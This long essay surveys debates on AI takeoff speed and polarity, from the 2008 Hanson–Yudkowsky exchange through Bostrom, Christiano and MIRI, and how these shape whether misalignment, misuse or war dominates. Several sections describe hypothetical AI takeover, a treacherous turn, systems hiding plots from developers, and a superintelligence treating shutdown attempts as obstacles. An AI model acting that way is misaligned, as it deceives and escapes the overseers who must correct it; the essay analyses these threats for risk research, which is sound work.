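# How takeoff speed and the number of leading AI projects change which AI risk is largest

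## What the risk sources are, and what takeoff speed and polarity mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows whether it would last days or decades, or whether one organisation or many would be leading AI development at the time. Researchers have argued over both questions since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated them in public. The questions attract interest partly because some people believe the answers determine which dangers deserve the most attention.

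The usual view is that a fast takeoff with a single leading project makes misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, the main danger. On this view, a slow takeoff spread over many projects shifts the danger towards deliberate misuse, war and the gradual erosion of institutions and values.

The idea also appears in textbooks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) begins with a diagram in which the path of development determines whether the world gets a long period of potentially catastrophic risks or a sudden arrival of existential ones, from which humanity could never recover. The curves, which Grey and Segerie call illustrative, are not based on data.

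"Main danger" can refer to a source's absolute risk or to its share of the total risk. Absolute risk is the probability that the source causes a catastrophe, and share is that probability divided by the total for all sources. The usual claim is about shares, so someone could accept it and still doubt that a slower takeoff makes a catastrophe from misaligned AI any less likely.

### The sources of risk

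By 2019 most writers on AI policy sorted harms into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) kept both categories and argued for a third, structural risk. They define misuse as a person's unethical use of AI, most clearly with malicious intent, as when a criminal fakes a voice to run an automated phishing attack. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both definitions concern the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the system or the system that failed. Structural risk concerns earlier causes. AI can change people's situation and incentives so that competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

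Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example is nuclear deterrence, which rests on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. AI that processes sensor data well enough to find submarines and missile launchers could destroy that confidence. A state that fears losing its missiles has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no autonomous weapons. Nobody would have misused AI and no system would have malfunctioned, but AI would have made the war more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know how plausible this is.

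They also tell the kinds of risk apart by asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. If the criminal had no motive or no access to the tool, the misuse would not happen. If the engineer were more careful, the accident probably wouldn't either. A structural risk would stay about the same whichever person changed their behaviour. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than which skier set it off.

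The 2019 scheme has no separate category for misalignment. It would fall under accidents, since a misaligned system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) treats it separately, as part of what he calls the control problem, which is how human intentions can govern what an advanced AI does. Within that, the alignment problem is to build AI agents whose goals are the intentions of the person they work for. The separation is useful because a misaligned system, unlike the car that crashes because it perceives poorly, may perceive and plan very well while pursuing the wrong goal. Every gain in ability then makes it more dangerous. Grey and Segerie give the example of the treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned throughout its training and shows different priorities once it is in use and capable enough to act on them.

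Dafoe's chapter also counts more risks as structural. A race can push developers to cut corners on safety, and he argues that the same pressure applies to anything people value that puts them at a competitive disadvantage, such as privacy, equality and sustainability. He calls this value erosion. He lists great-power war separately, because AI could make conflicts escalate faster than humans can manage and could give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Value erosion, great-power war and misuse make up most of the risks usually assigned to a slow, distributed takeoff.

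Some real cases don't fit neatly under one heading. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators blamed its vision system, which would make the death a plain accident, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show a structural cause behind an apparent accident. One could as easily call it negligence, which doesn't clearly fit any of the categories. This complaint comes up in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online discussion. One participant took the objection to be that perhaps most existential risk comes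 from careless acts that nobody meant to end in disaster. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company was at fault.

Grey and Segerie keep misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risk (close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk) as causes, but treat accidents as an amplifier that makes the other risks more likely and more severe. They add that most risks combine several causes, and they cite an analysis of over 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Writers also disagree about whether a gradual loss of human influence to AI systems counts as misalignment or as structural risk. So two forecasters who expect exactly the same events can report different shares of risk for each source because they classify the mixed cases differently.

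### Two definitions of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives his bands: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The guide also gives the equation behind them:

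rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system by adding effort. If the system begins to supply much of that effort itself, optimization power grows as the system improves, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises as quickly.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure takeoff from near human-level AI to the point when AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or when it does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by theirs.

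In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth rather than calendar time. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. Christiano expects a slow takeoff. He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so someone will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world.

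The general form of the test compares a doubling in *n* years with earlier doublings in 4*n* years, so it can be applied to history. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, examined estimates of world output back to prehistory and found only two apparent cases of a takeoff faster than "slow". These were the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and, less certainly because the records are so thin, the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. A change that took six thousand years could therefore count as faster than "slow", because the general test measures how abrupt growth is compared with earlier growth, regardless of how many years it takes.

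*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an online post to which Christiano replied, argues that even perfectly smooth progress in AI can count as fast on this test. Suppose human output stays at 1, AI output adds to it, and AI output multiplies by *g* every year. The first one-year doubling of world output then begins when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2).

- If AI output triples each year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as humans do. Four years earlier AI produced about 1% as much. World output has then nearly doubled in those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The takeoff is slow, just.
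- If AI output grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. World output has grown by about 12% in the preceding four years. The takeoff is fast, although AI output has followed the same smooth exponential curve all along.

Christiano accepted the threshold of roughly threefold growth. His essay had put 30% on a fast takeoff, and in the reply he raised this to 40–50%, with nearly all of the probability on futures close to the boundary. He expected humans and AI working together to produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, which would slow the takeoff, but another participant thought this effect small enough to ignore. Christiano also conceded that whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow may depend on how one values AI research compared with other mental work, so the same future could be slow by one measure of output and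 fast by another.

Bostrom's bands and Christiano's test can also give opposite answers. If middling AI systems spread through offices and factories and double world output in four years, and then one laboratory's system goes from human level to superintelligence in five days, the takeoff is fast by Bostrom's bands but slow by Christiano's test. The reverse is true if a human-level system improves over twenty years while law and caution keep it out of most workplaces, until the barriers fall and world output doubles in a single year. The difference matters a good deal for misalignment, because Bostrom's bands measure the time available to study AI at the dangerous level, while Christiano's test roughly indicates how much practice people will have had with weaker systems, and how much the world will have changed, when that level arrives.

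### Speed, continuity, locality and diffusion

Much of the confusion about takeoff comes from using "fast" and "slow" to cover several different questions. Barnett, who compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, reported that when he asked people to make their terms precise, they often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Christiano's opening sentence contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm. *AI takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, defines a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local, and adds that it involves an AI gaining power without human control, so part of the link between a hard takeoff and misalignment is true by definition. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* splits the dispute into four key questions, including whether AI that improves AI sets off a feedback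 loop and whether progress would jump near human level even without one. Ranking the risks requires separate names for four properties.

**Speed** is the calendar time the takeoff lasts.

**Continuity** is the absence of large jumps above the earlier trend. Continuous progress can still be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the researcher Tom Davidson's work, describes early AI systems that speed up AI research a little, later ones that speed it up more, and near-human ones that do the vast majority of it. The last stages pass much faster than the first, though no single insight causes a leap. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" for this property, arguing that policy makers who hear "slow" will think they have plenty of time.

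**Locality** is whether the takeoff happens inside one project or across many. It leads to polarity, the number of actors who end up with decisive AI capability. A unipolar world has one such actor, and a multipolar world has several. The textbook by CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, lists polarity alongside speed and continuity and adds homogeneity, which is how similar the AI systems are. Homogeneity matters for misalignment because ten rival projects that train their systems in much the same way could all build in the same flaw.

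**Diffusion** is the spread of a capability from the place that first had it into the wider economy and to competitors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) treats technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate things to forecast. It discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047 and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Changes in the wording of such questions can move answers by ten to fifteen years, which is too little to explain most of the 69-year gap. Many respondents evidently expect a very long wait between AI gaining an ability and people putting it to use.

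### The four combinations

The usual claim depends on takeoff speed and polarity. The table gives one invented future for each combination of the two, using Cotton-Barratt and Ord's bands for speed.

| | One leading project (unipolar) | Several leading projects (multipolar) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast (days to months)** | A laboratory's system learns to improve its own software and passes far beyond human ability in six weeks. No rival has anything comparable. | Four laboratories in two countries reach human-level AI in the same month by similar methods. All four systems pass far beyond human ability by the end of the season. |
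| **Slow (years to decades)** | A state-backed consortium leads from the start. AI improves over fifteen years, and the consortium turns its early lead into control of the world's industry and weapons. | Dozens of firms and governments run AI of similar quality. Over twenty years it takes over more and more work in companies, armies and ministries. |

The usual claim compares a fast unipolar future with a slow multipolar one. These differ in both speed and polarity, so comparing them doesn't show which property matters. To tell which one matters, we also need to consider the fast multipolar and slow unipolar futures.

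In the four-laboratory case, if fast takeoffs favour misalignment because they leave no time to find and correct a system's faults, misalignment should remain the largest danger, however many laboratories there are. If they favour it because a lone system has no rival able to check it, the four systems might restrain one another, and misalignment should make up a smaller share of the risk. Meanwhile, two countries are watching each other's abilities change by the week, which is the situation in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument about striking first applies most strongly. The two-sentence claim alone is not enough to tell which danger is largest.

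AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that a slow takeoff may still end with one project in control, even though slowness should let others catch up. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and a soft takeoff, in this usage, is something like the Industrial Revolution run ten to a hundred times faster. At that pace, a one-year lead equals ten to a hundred years of progress at the old speed. The opposing view, which the post also sets out, is that large jumps in technology are very rare, one project is most unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world, rivals trade for and steal what they lack, and coalitions form against whoever is ahead. A few months later the post's author found an important flaw in one of its key arguments, and *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* offers a repaired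 version, so the case for a slow unipolar future is weaker than the original post suggested. If such a future did come about, the consortium would have had fifteen years to work on alignment with no close competitor to hurry it. The most obvious remaining danger is that its leaders would use it to rule everyone else, which the two-sentence claim does not mention.

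## Where Hanson and Yudkowsky located the danger in 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed most about locality, and each man's view of the main danger followed from his position on it. They argued in late 2008 in long posts and comments on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange as a book. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself explosively.

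Hanson expected abrupt change. He counted four past jumps in growth, at the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and thought a fifth would be well overdue within a century. He expected the transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. The world economy now takes about fifteen years to double, so this would probably count as fast by Christiano's later test. Yudkowsky remarked that most of his critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part.

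Speed mattered to Hanson because it affects locality. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could double its ability in about an hour, far less time than rival teams would need to catch up or react. He estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, whether or not catastrophe followed, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%.

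### Why Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead

Yudkowsky distinguished between improving things and improving the process that improves them. Cats are a product of evolution, but they did not redesign it. Scientists build on earlier science, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be different, because each gain in ability would help it find the next. He called this recursive self-improvement.

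His illustration was a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total return grows in a straight line, *y* = *m* × *t*. If you buy more bonds with it, the growth depends on how much you already have:

d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*

The solution is an exponential curve. Yudkowsky did not think equations like this could describe a real self-improving AI, and he used them only to show why past trends might be a poor guide.

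Yudkowsky did not expect the feedback to produce rapid growth in every case. He thought self-improving AI would behave like a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average and grows without limit if each releases 1.0006. After ten thousand rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to about a four-hundredth of its size and the second has grown about four-hundredfold. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, improved some of its own rules for a while and then stalled. A better system might cross the threshold and keep improving. Anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

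He also saw no sign of steep diminishing returns in the evolution of intelligence. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Natural selection had produced human intelligence at a fairly steady pace.

Yudkowsky used recursion to explain why the rise would be fast, and insights to explain why it would happen in one place. By insights he meant knowledge that makes a range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. If progress depends on a few insights, a project that finds one can be far ahead of a project that hasn't. He also thought there was a lot of available computing power that nobody yet knew how to use well, so a project with the right insight could gain a great deal without building more hardware. Rivals would find it hard to copy the gains because their systems would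 have different designs.

Even a tiny lead could matter. Yudkowsky imagined simulated researchers who think ten thousand times faster than people, so a fifty-minute lead would give them nearly a year of extra research. He presented this as the easier case and expected AI to be even less stable.

### Why the first system's goals would settle everything

Suppose one AI has pulled far ahead. Yudkowsky asked what it would do if it had advanced nanotechnology and nobody else did. He gave it two options, with invented payoffs measured in whatever the AI values:

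| Option | Payoff to the AI |
|---|---|
| Share the technology and trade | 10 |
| Take over the universe | 1,000 |

People trade with one another partly because they cannot simply take everything. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to take everything would lack this reason to trade, and that unless its goals gave weight to human welfare, it would take everything and use the atoms in our bodies for something else. He thought some possible minds, given the same opportunity, would not kill anyone or even tell people how to live. But because no rival could stop the leading system, its goals would determine which of these futures we got.

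This is also why he paid less attention to people using AI to impose their politics. He complained that some AI projects wanted to build in "libertarianism" or "social democracy" or whatever their founder liked. He thought a project that incompetent would destroy the world before its politics mattered. He treated whether those politics would be a good idea if the system worked as a separate question.

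Locality made the danger more acute, but Yudkowsky did not think that removing it would make people safe. In a comment, he imagined many misaligned AIs developing at the same rate and trading improvements. Humans could not apply those improvements to their own brains, so the AIs might reach a compromise and destroy humanity together. Hanson replied about the nanotechnology example but did not address this point. In the earlier case of four laboratories reaching human-level AI in the same month, Yudkowsky's argument implies that competition between the systems protects people only if at least one of them aims to do so.

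### Why Hanson expected many projects to rise together

Hanson opened with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which develops tools that help it develop better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. He thought the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought that even seeing modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

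Hanson thought minds were like this too. He defended Cyc, Lenat's later project to write down a huge amount of common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If Lenat was right, a clever new design would not let one project leap ahead, and projects would gain by sharing what they knew. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, only English words arranged in data structures, and that he wouldn't fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of a moon. This was one of the main cruxes. If ability comes mostly from accumulated content, it spreads through sale, copying and imitation, whereas a breakthrough in design can remain with whoever made it.

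In a 2010 post included in the book, Hanson compared minds with cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, but nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to build a city that takes over the world. He thought minds, like cities, improve mostly by getting many details right.

Hanson also argued that modern producers depend on parts, ideas and workers from all over the world, which people who imagine the future tend to forget. He listed factors that determine how far a winner gets ahead of its competitors, including how much information leaks, how many standards competitors share and whether they buy from each other. He thought humans gained an enormous lead over other animals because innovations could not leak across the species boundary, while farmers and industrialists, whose methods did leak, gained much smaller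 leads. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but added recursive self-improvement.

Hanson worked this through in most detail for whole-brain emulations, computer models of particular people's brains that are accurate enough to do those people's work. He thought they would probably arrive before hand-coded AI. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. News of a success would draw in more money, and since there probably aren't many ways to emulate a brain, the leader was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. Different groups might be the first to make an emulation, to sell one, and to make them cheaply. The winner could make trillions of dollars. A leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson thought self-interest would discourage it from destroying everyone else.

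Shulman objected that an emulation project could put its own product to work on research. He wrote the rate of progress as

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

where *s* is the total researcher-years spent on improving emulations, *h* is the hardware available and *e* is the number of simulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. More research raises *e*, which speeds up research. A project with enough hardware could therefore set off an explosion even if the same software on less hardware would have improved slowly.

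Hanson called this a basic economic confusion, because anyone's money can pay for research, not just profits from emulations. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would get its researchers at wholesale prices while competitors paid retail, and that this advantage would build on itself.

### Hanson's fear of a total war

If Hanson was right about leaks and trade, the leading project would get rich but could not rule, so he saw less reason to worry about its goals. He worried about people who would expect the winner to take everything and act on that belief.

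In the post *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson pointed out that any new technology can be described as a war, because some people gain more from it than others. A group that believes its opponents want total victory will refuse to share technology, suppress dissent at home and devote everything to winning. Once a substantial group believes this, others have good reason to behave the same way, so the belief is self-fulfilling. Big technologies are particularly dangerous because they give those who are losing hope of overtaking the leaders and make the leaders afraid of being overtaken. He asked writers to be careful even when discussing the possibility, in case other groups took such talk as evidence of hostile plans.

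Hanson applied this to Yudkowsky's own project. He thought that announcing plans to build an AI that will take over the world sounded like declaring total war on the rest of the world. He compared the AI's builders to a human who shows that he means to squash an ant, and who is in serious trouble if the ant turns out to be much stronger than he thought. If AI cannot easily take over the world, projects that say they plan to do it could start a harmful conflict for nothing.

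Yudkowsky protested that he wrote software, shopped at supermarkets and had not stabbed anyone. His more substantial reply was to distinguish three possible situations:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if competitors keep their technology secret.
- Progress is steep enough for one competitor to dominate if they keep secrets, but not if they share.
- Progress contains sudden jumps, or is naturally hard to share, so someone gets the option of taking over even if everyone has been trading.

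He thought fear could be self-fulfilling only in the second situation. He thought nanotechnology was probably in that situation, but he put AI in the third, where avoiding talk of a winner would not prevent one.

They also disagreed strongly about a world with a single ruler, which Bostrom calls a singleton. Hanson was wary of the total war that creating one might require. Yudkowsky found the alternative abhorrent, because he imagined countless independent powers wasting the universe's resources on defence and on races to seize more, with nobody able to stop a sadist from torturing simulated minds in private. He wanted some global authority, though it could be a constitution that a majority controls rather than a superintelligence. He saw dangers in a multipolar future too, but most of them lay far beyond the first years of takeoff.

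Shulman was most worried about a third possibility, a government using emulations to seize power. A country with much of the world's computing hardware could scan only loyal experts, run enormous numbers of copies and keep restoring them from saved versions so their values didn't drift. The copies could make rebellion impossible by controlling military robots and watching the population. They could then extend the state's control to the rest of the world. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private firm, and he wanted treaties backed by inspection. Hanson replied with a parody of a Cold War speech and said that war was rare and becoming rarer.

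### What they shared and what they left out

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of these exchanges suggests. Both thought that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson also accepted Yudkowsky's strategy if Yudkowsky's assumptions were right. If an AI could rise that fast, and nobody could prevent others from trying, he agreed that the only reasonable course was to be the first to build a friendly one, and said he might well join the effort.

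Neither Hanson, in *Total Tech Wars*, nor Yudkowsky, in his reply, considered terrorists using a widely available AI model. Hanson valued leaks because they would keep the leader's advantage small. He had in mind competitors that were firms and countries with something to lose, but leaks can also reach people who have no interest in selling anything.

Hanson did not treat the gradual displacement of humans as a danger in itself. In his own scenario, emulations and their owners would soon dominate the economy. Shulman objected that most biological humans would then be unable to earn a living and would be a weak and tiny minority on their own planet. Hanson answered that being a weak minority mattered only if you imagined wars.

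### The later exchanges

They debated the question again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. According to Dai and Crowley's wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which has the same title as the book, the 2011 debate covered the same themes.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He complained that Bostrom had carefully worked out the consequences of an intelligence explosion but given almost no argument that one project could produce it. To take over the world, he argued, the project would have to improve software faster than the rest of the world combined, but better software also helps everyone else write software. Secrecy would stop rivals from building on the project's work but cut off the revenue it needed to grow. In his nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen the choice between reasonable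 designs make a huge difference. The one exception he allowed was brain emulation, which could plausibly bring a sudden gain because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful.

Hanson's objection depended on whether progress is "lumpy", meaning that it arrives in a few large pieces. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives some of his evidence. He said that, judging by citations per paper, academic progress isn't lumpy in any field, and that studies of innovation find that most of it consists of many little things. He therefore thought AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning, and at the time of that conversation he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away.

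Yudkowsky later conceded that his side of the 2008 debate had also failed to foresee how deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, would progress. During the 2010s it advanced and generalised much sooner and faster than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He did not find this reassuring, and mentioned it while explaining that he was confident an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could improve itself explosively, but much less sure how far below that level the process might start. He warned people not to take this uncertainty as evidence that AI would first have to be far smarter than humans.

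## The case that a fast, concentrated takeoff makes misalignment the dominant risk

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued mainly that one system would pull far ahead of everything else. That alone does not make misalignment the largest risk. One must also explain why the system's goals would be wrong and why nobody else would do as much damage first. Bostrom's book and more recent work by Yudkowsky and his colleagues supply most of the missing parts, and the full argument has five premises:

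1. There is little time to find and fix a system's faults.
2. Tests on weak systems do not cover systems that are able to win a conflict with humanity.
3. The leader's system gains a decisive strategic advantage, so its goals decide the outcome.
4. Rivals and criminals have too short a window to do comparable harm.
5. Aligning such a system at the first attempt is unlikely to succeed.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humans with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on us than on themselves. He argues that our fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. Our one advantage, he says, is that we act first, so he asks whether people could set the initial conditions of an intelligence explosion so that humanity survives it.

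The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, is much more pessimistic. Its introductory essay *The Problem* argues that any system that can complete long and difficult projects must keep pursuing its objective when something gets in the way, as the chess program Stockfish does when it finds another route to a win after its opponent blocks one. According to the essay, a superintelligence would do the same, and people who tried to shut it down or change its goals would be obstacles. Because power and resources help with almost any goal, MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to take control and use up what humans need to live, even without malice. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

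### How little time there would be

If a takeoff lasts six weeks, a laboratory that notices a fault in its system has at most six weeks to diagnose it, retrain the system and check the result. MIRI points out that present AI methods depend on repeatedly failing, learning from the failures and trying again. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues similarly that society as a whole would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

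MIRI's evidence that general AI would stay near human level only briefly includes the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a debate in which Yudkowsky cited Go and Christiano cited chess programs, which improved gradually. Examples like these can support either view, so they don't tell us much about how long general AI would stay near human level.

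Calendar time may also be a poor measure of how much work people could get done. MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do. In six weeks they would have more than a thousand years of thinking time, and they could spend some of it on alignment. But developers would have to trust the results, and MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align a superintelligence.

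Developers can also run out of time in a slow takeoff. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an online post, describes a leading developer that knows how to align a superintelligence but needs time to do it. It skips the work because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power, and everyone dies. A leader that is far ahead has less reason to fear competitors, so concentration could give developers more time. Astral Codex Ten notes that in a fast takeoff a single actor would have complete control of the process and, if it were wise enough, could do everything right without having to persuade anyone else. So the premise about time holds only if the takeoff is too fast for the leader to stop or the leader chooses not to stop.

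### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book-length version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, explains what they consider the fundamental difficulty. Developers can experiment safely only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist their attempts to align it, but their methods have to work once it could kill everyone if it preferred to.

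They illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could make him mock dictator of your town first and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople would be watching him and could beat him up, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. An AI with no chance of taking over is in Bob's position during the trial. If it behaves well, it may have good goals, or it may have no better option.

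Developers could try to trick a weak AI into believing that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any system the trick works on is weaker than one that could really take over, and that believing in a fake weapon is different from building a real one and understanding it in detail. Developers could instead use a theory of how AI minds work to predict what a stronger system would do, but nobody would have tested the theory on that system, whose workings might have changed a great deal as it improved.

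Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a bargain with aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newtonian mechanics would have an enormous number of successful predictions to support it. The delivery would still fail, because Newton's theory breaks down near the speed of light, and the only warnings would be small anomalies such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

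Even with a slow takeoff and several leading projects, there would be a gap between the last AI system that developers test safely and the first that could overpower humanity. If AI took twenty years to go from harmless to overwhelming, there would still be some point after which a mistake was fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about a plan to have several superintelligences police one another, since people would have only one chance to find out whether it worked. If ability grows slowly, the systems on either side of the gap may be almost the same, whereas in a six-week takeoff they could differ enormously.

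*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold. In the book's story, an AI called Sable develops its own goals at one distinct moment, while working on difficult mathematics. The review also criticizes the book for treating AI helpers as either too weak to do much for alignment research or too dangerous to trust.

If progress is continuous, the risk from misalignment depends heavily on when AI systems start plotting against their developers. If they start long before they could win, developers can catch clumsy plotters and test ways to prevent plotting. If they start only after surpassing the best human experts, developers will already have had very capable assistants that were not plotting against them. In the worst case, which lies between these two, systems learn to hide their plans before they can win. Developers can then study only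 the systems that hide badly, and a method that seems to prevent plotting may have taught the system to conceal it.

A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* grants that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. That would give people a warning. But the commenter thinks an AI with a 95% chance of taking over would still be in a significantly new environment.

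This seems right, but it doesn't follow that alignment would fail there. Engineers often rely on tests that differ from real conditions, such as crash tests for cars. Because of this gap, successful tests cannot show that a superintelligence is safe. But concluding that it probably isn't safe also requires reasons to think that the methods would fail to carry over.

### Whether one system's goals would decide the outcome

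A project that used a decisive strategic advantage to remove its rivals would create a singleton, the single ruling power that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. A singleton could prevent wars and leave most other things alone, but nobody could overrule it, so its goals would decide the outcome, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008. Hoffman writes in *Paths to singleton* that whether the AI's values are compatible with human survival might then be the only problem that matters, while in a world with several powers, building institutions that reward cooperation may be more important.

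Bostrom expects a large lead because of what he calls the crossover, the point after which most of the effort going into improving a system comes from the system itself (*Superintelligence 6*). Before then, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, as the AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out in the discussion under her reading guide (KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*). If other projects can draw on the same research, they may improve about as quickly. After the crossover, the leader's progress depends mostly on its own system, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's summary of Bostrom's chapter of the same name, he thinks growth will most probably be exponential after the crossover, which raises the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast."

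In the discussion under Grace's guide, Christiano was more doubtful that a slower takeoff would give one project a decisive advantage. Another reader had quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even then the team would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that very fast gains could give a project a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such gains.

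Others in the discussion thought output was the wrong thing to compare. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, each with millions of people. The Spaniards had help from local rebels and from diseases to which they were immune, so they didn't win through technology alone. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have help too, since it might take over by advising one side in a war between humans. The comparison makes it easier to see how a small force could win, but the Aztecs and Incas had never met anyone like the Spaniards. A government that had watched AI improve for ten years would be better prepared.

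Even if an AI system gains a decisive advantage, its own goals decide the outcome only if alignment fails. If it reliably does what its owners want, their goals decide the outcome, and the danger is that they use the system to seize power.

### Whether anyone else has time to do harm

People outside the project who want to misuse the leading system must steal it, buy access to it or build something similar. They may then need materials, money and other people before they can do much harm. A terrorist group that needs a year to build a weapon will not finish before a six-week takeoff is over. On these assumptions, a fast takeoff leaves less time for misuse than a slow one, even if the same groups want to do harm in both.

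MIRI has a stronger reason for setting misuse aside. It thinks nobody could use a superintelligence as a weapon, because nobody knows how to make one pursue a chosen goal, good or bad. On this view, a dictator who built one would lose control of it just as a democracy would. This argument holds only if alignment is difficult. If alignment is easy, the owners of the leading system can direct it against anyone they like. The premise about a short window doesn't cover these owners, because they are neither rivals nor criminals.

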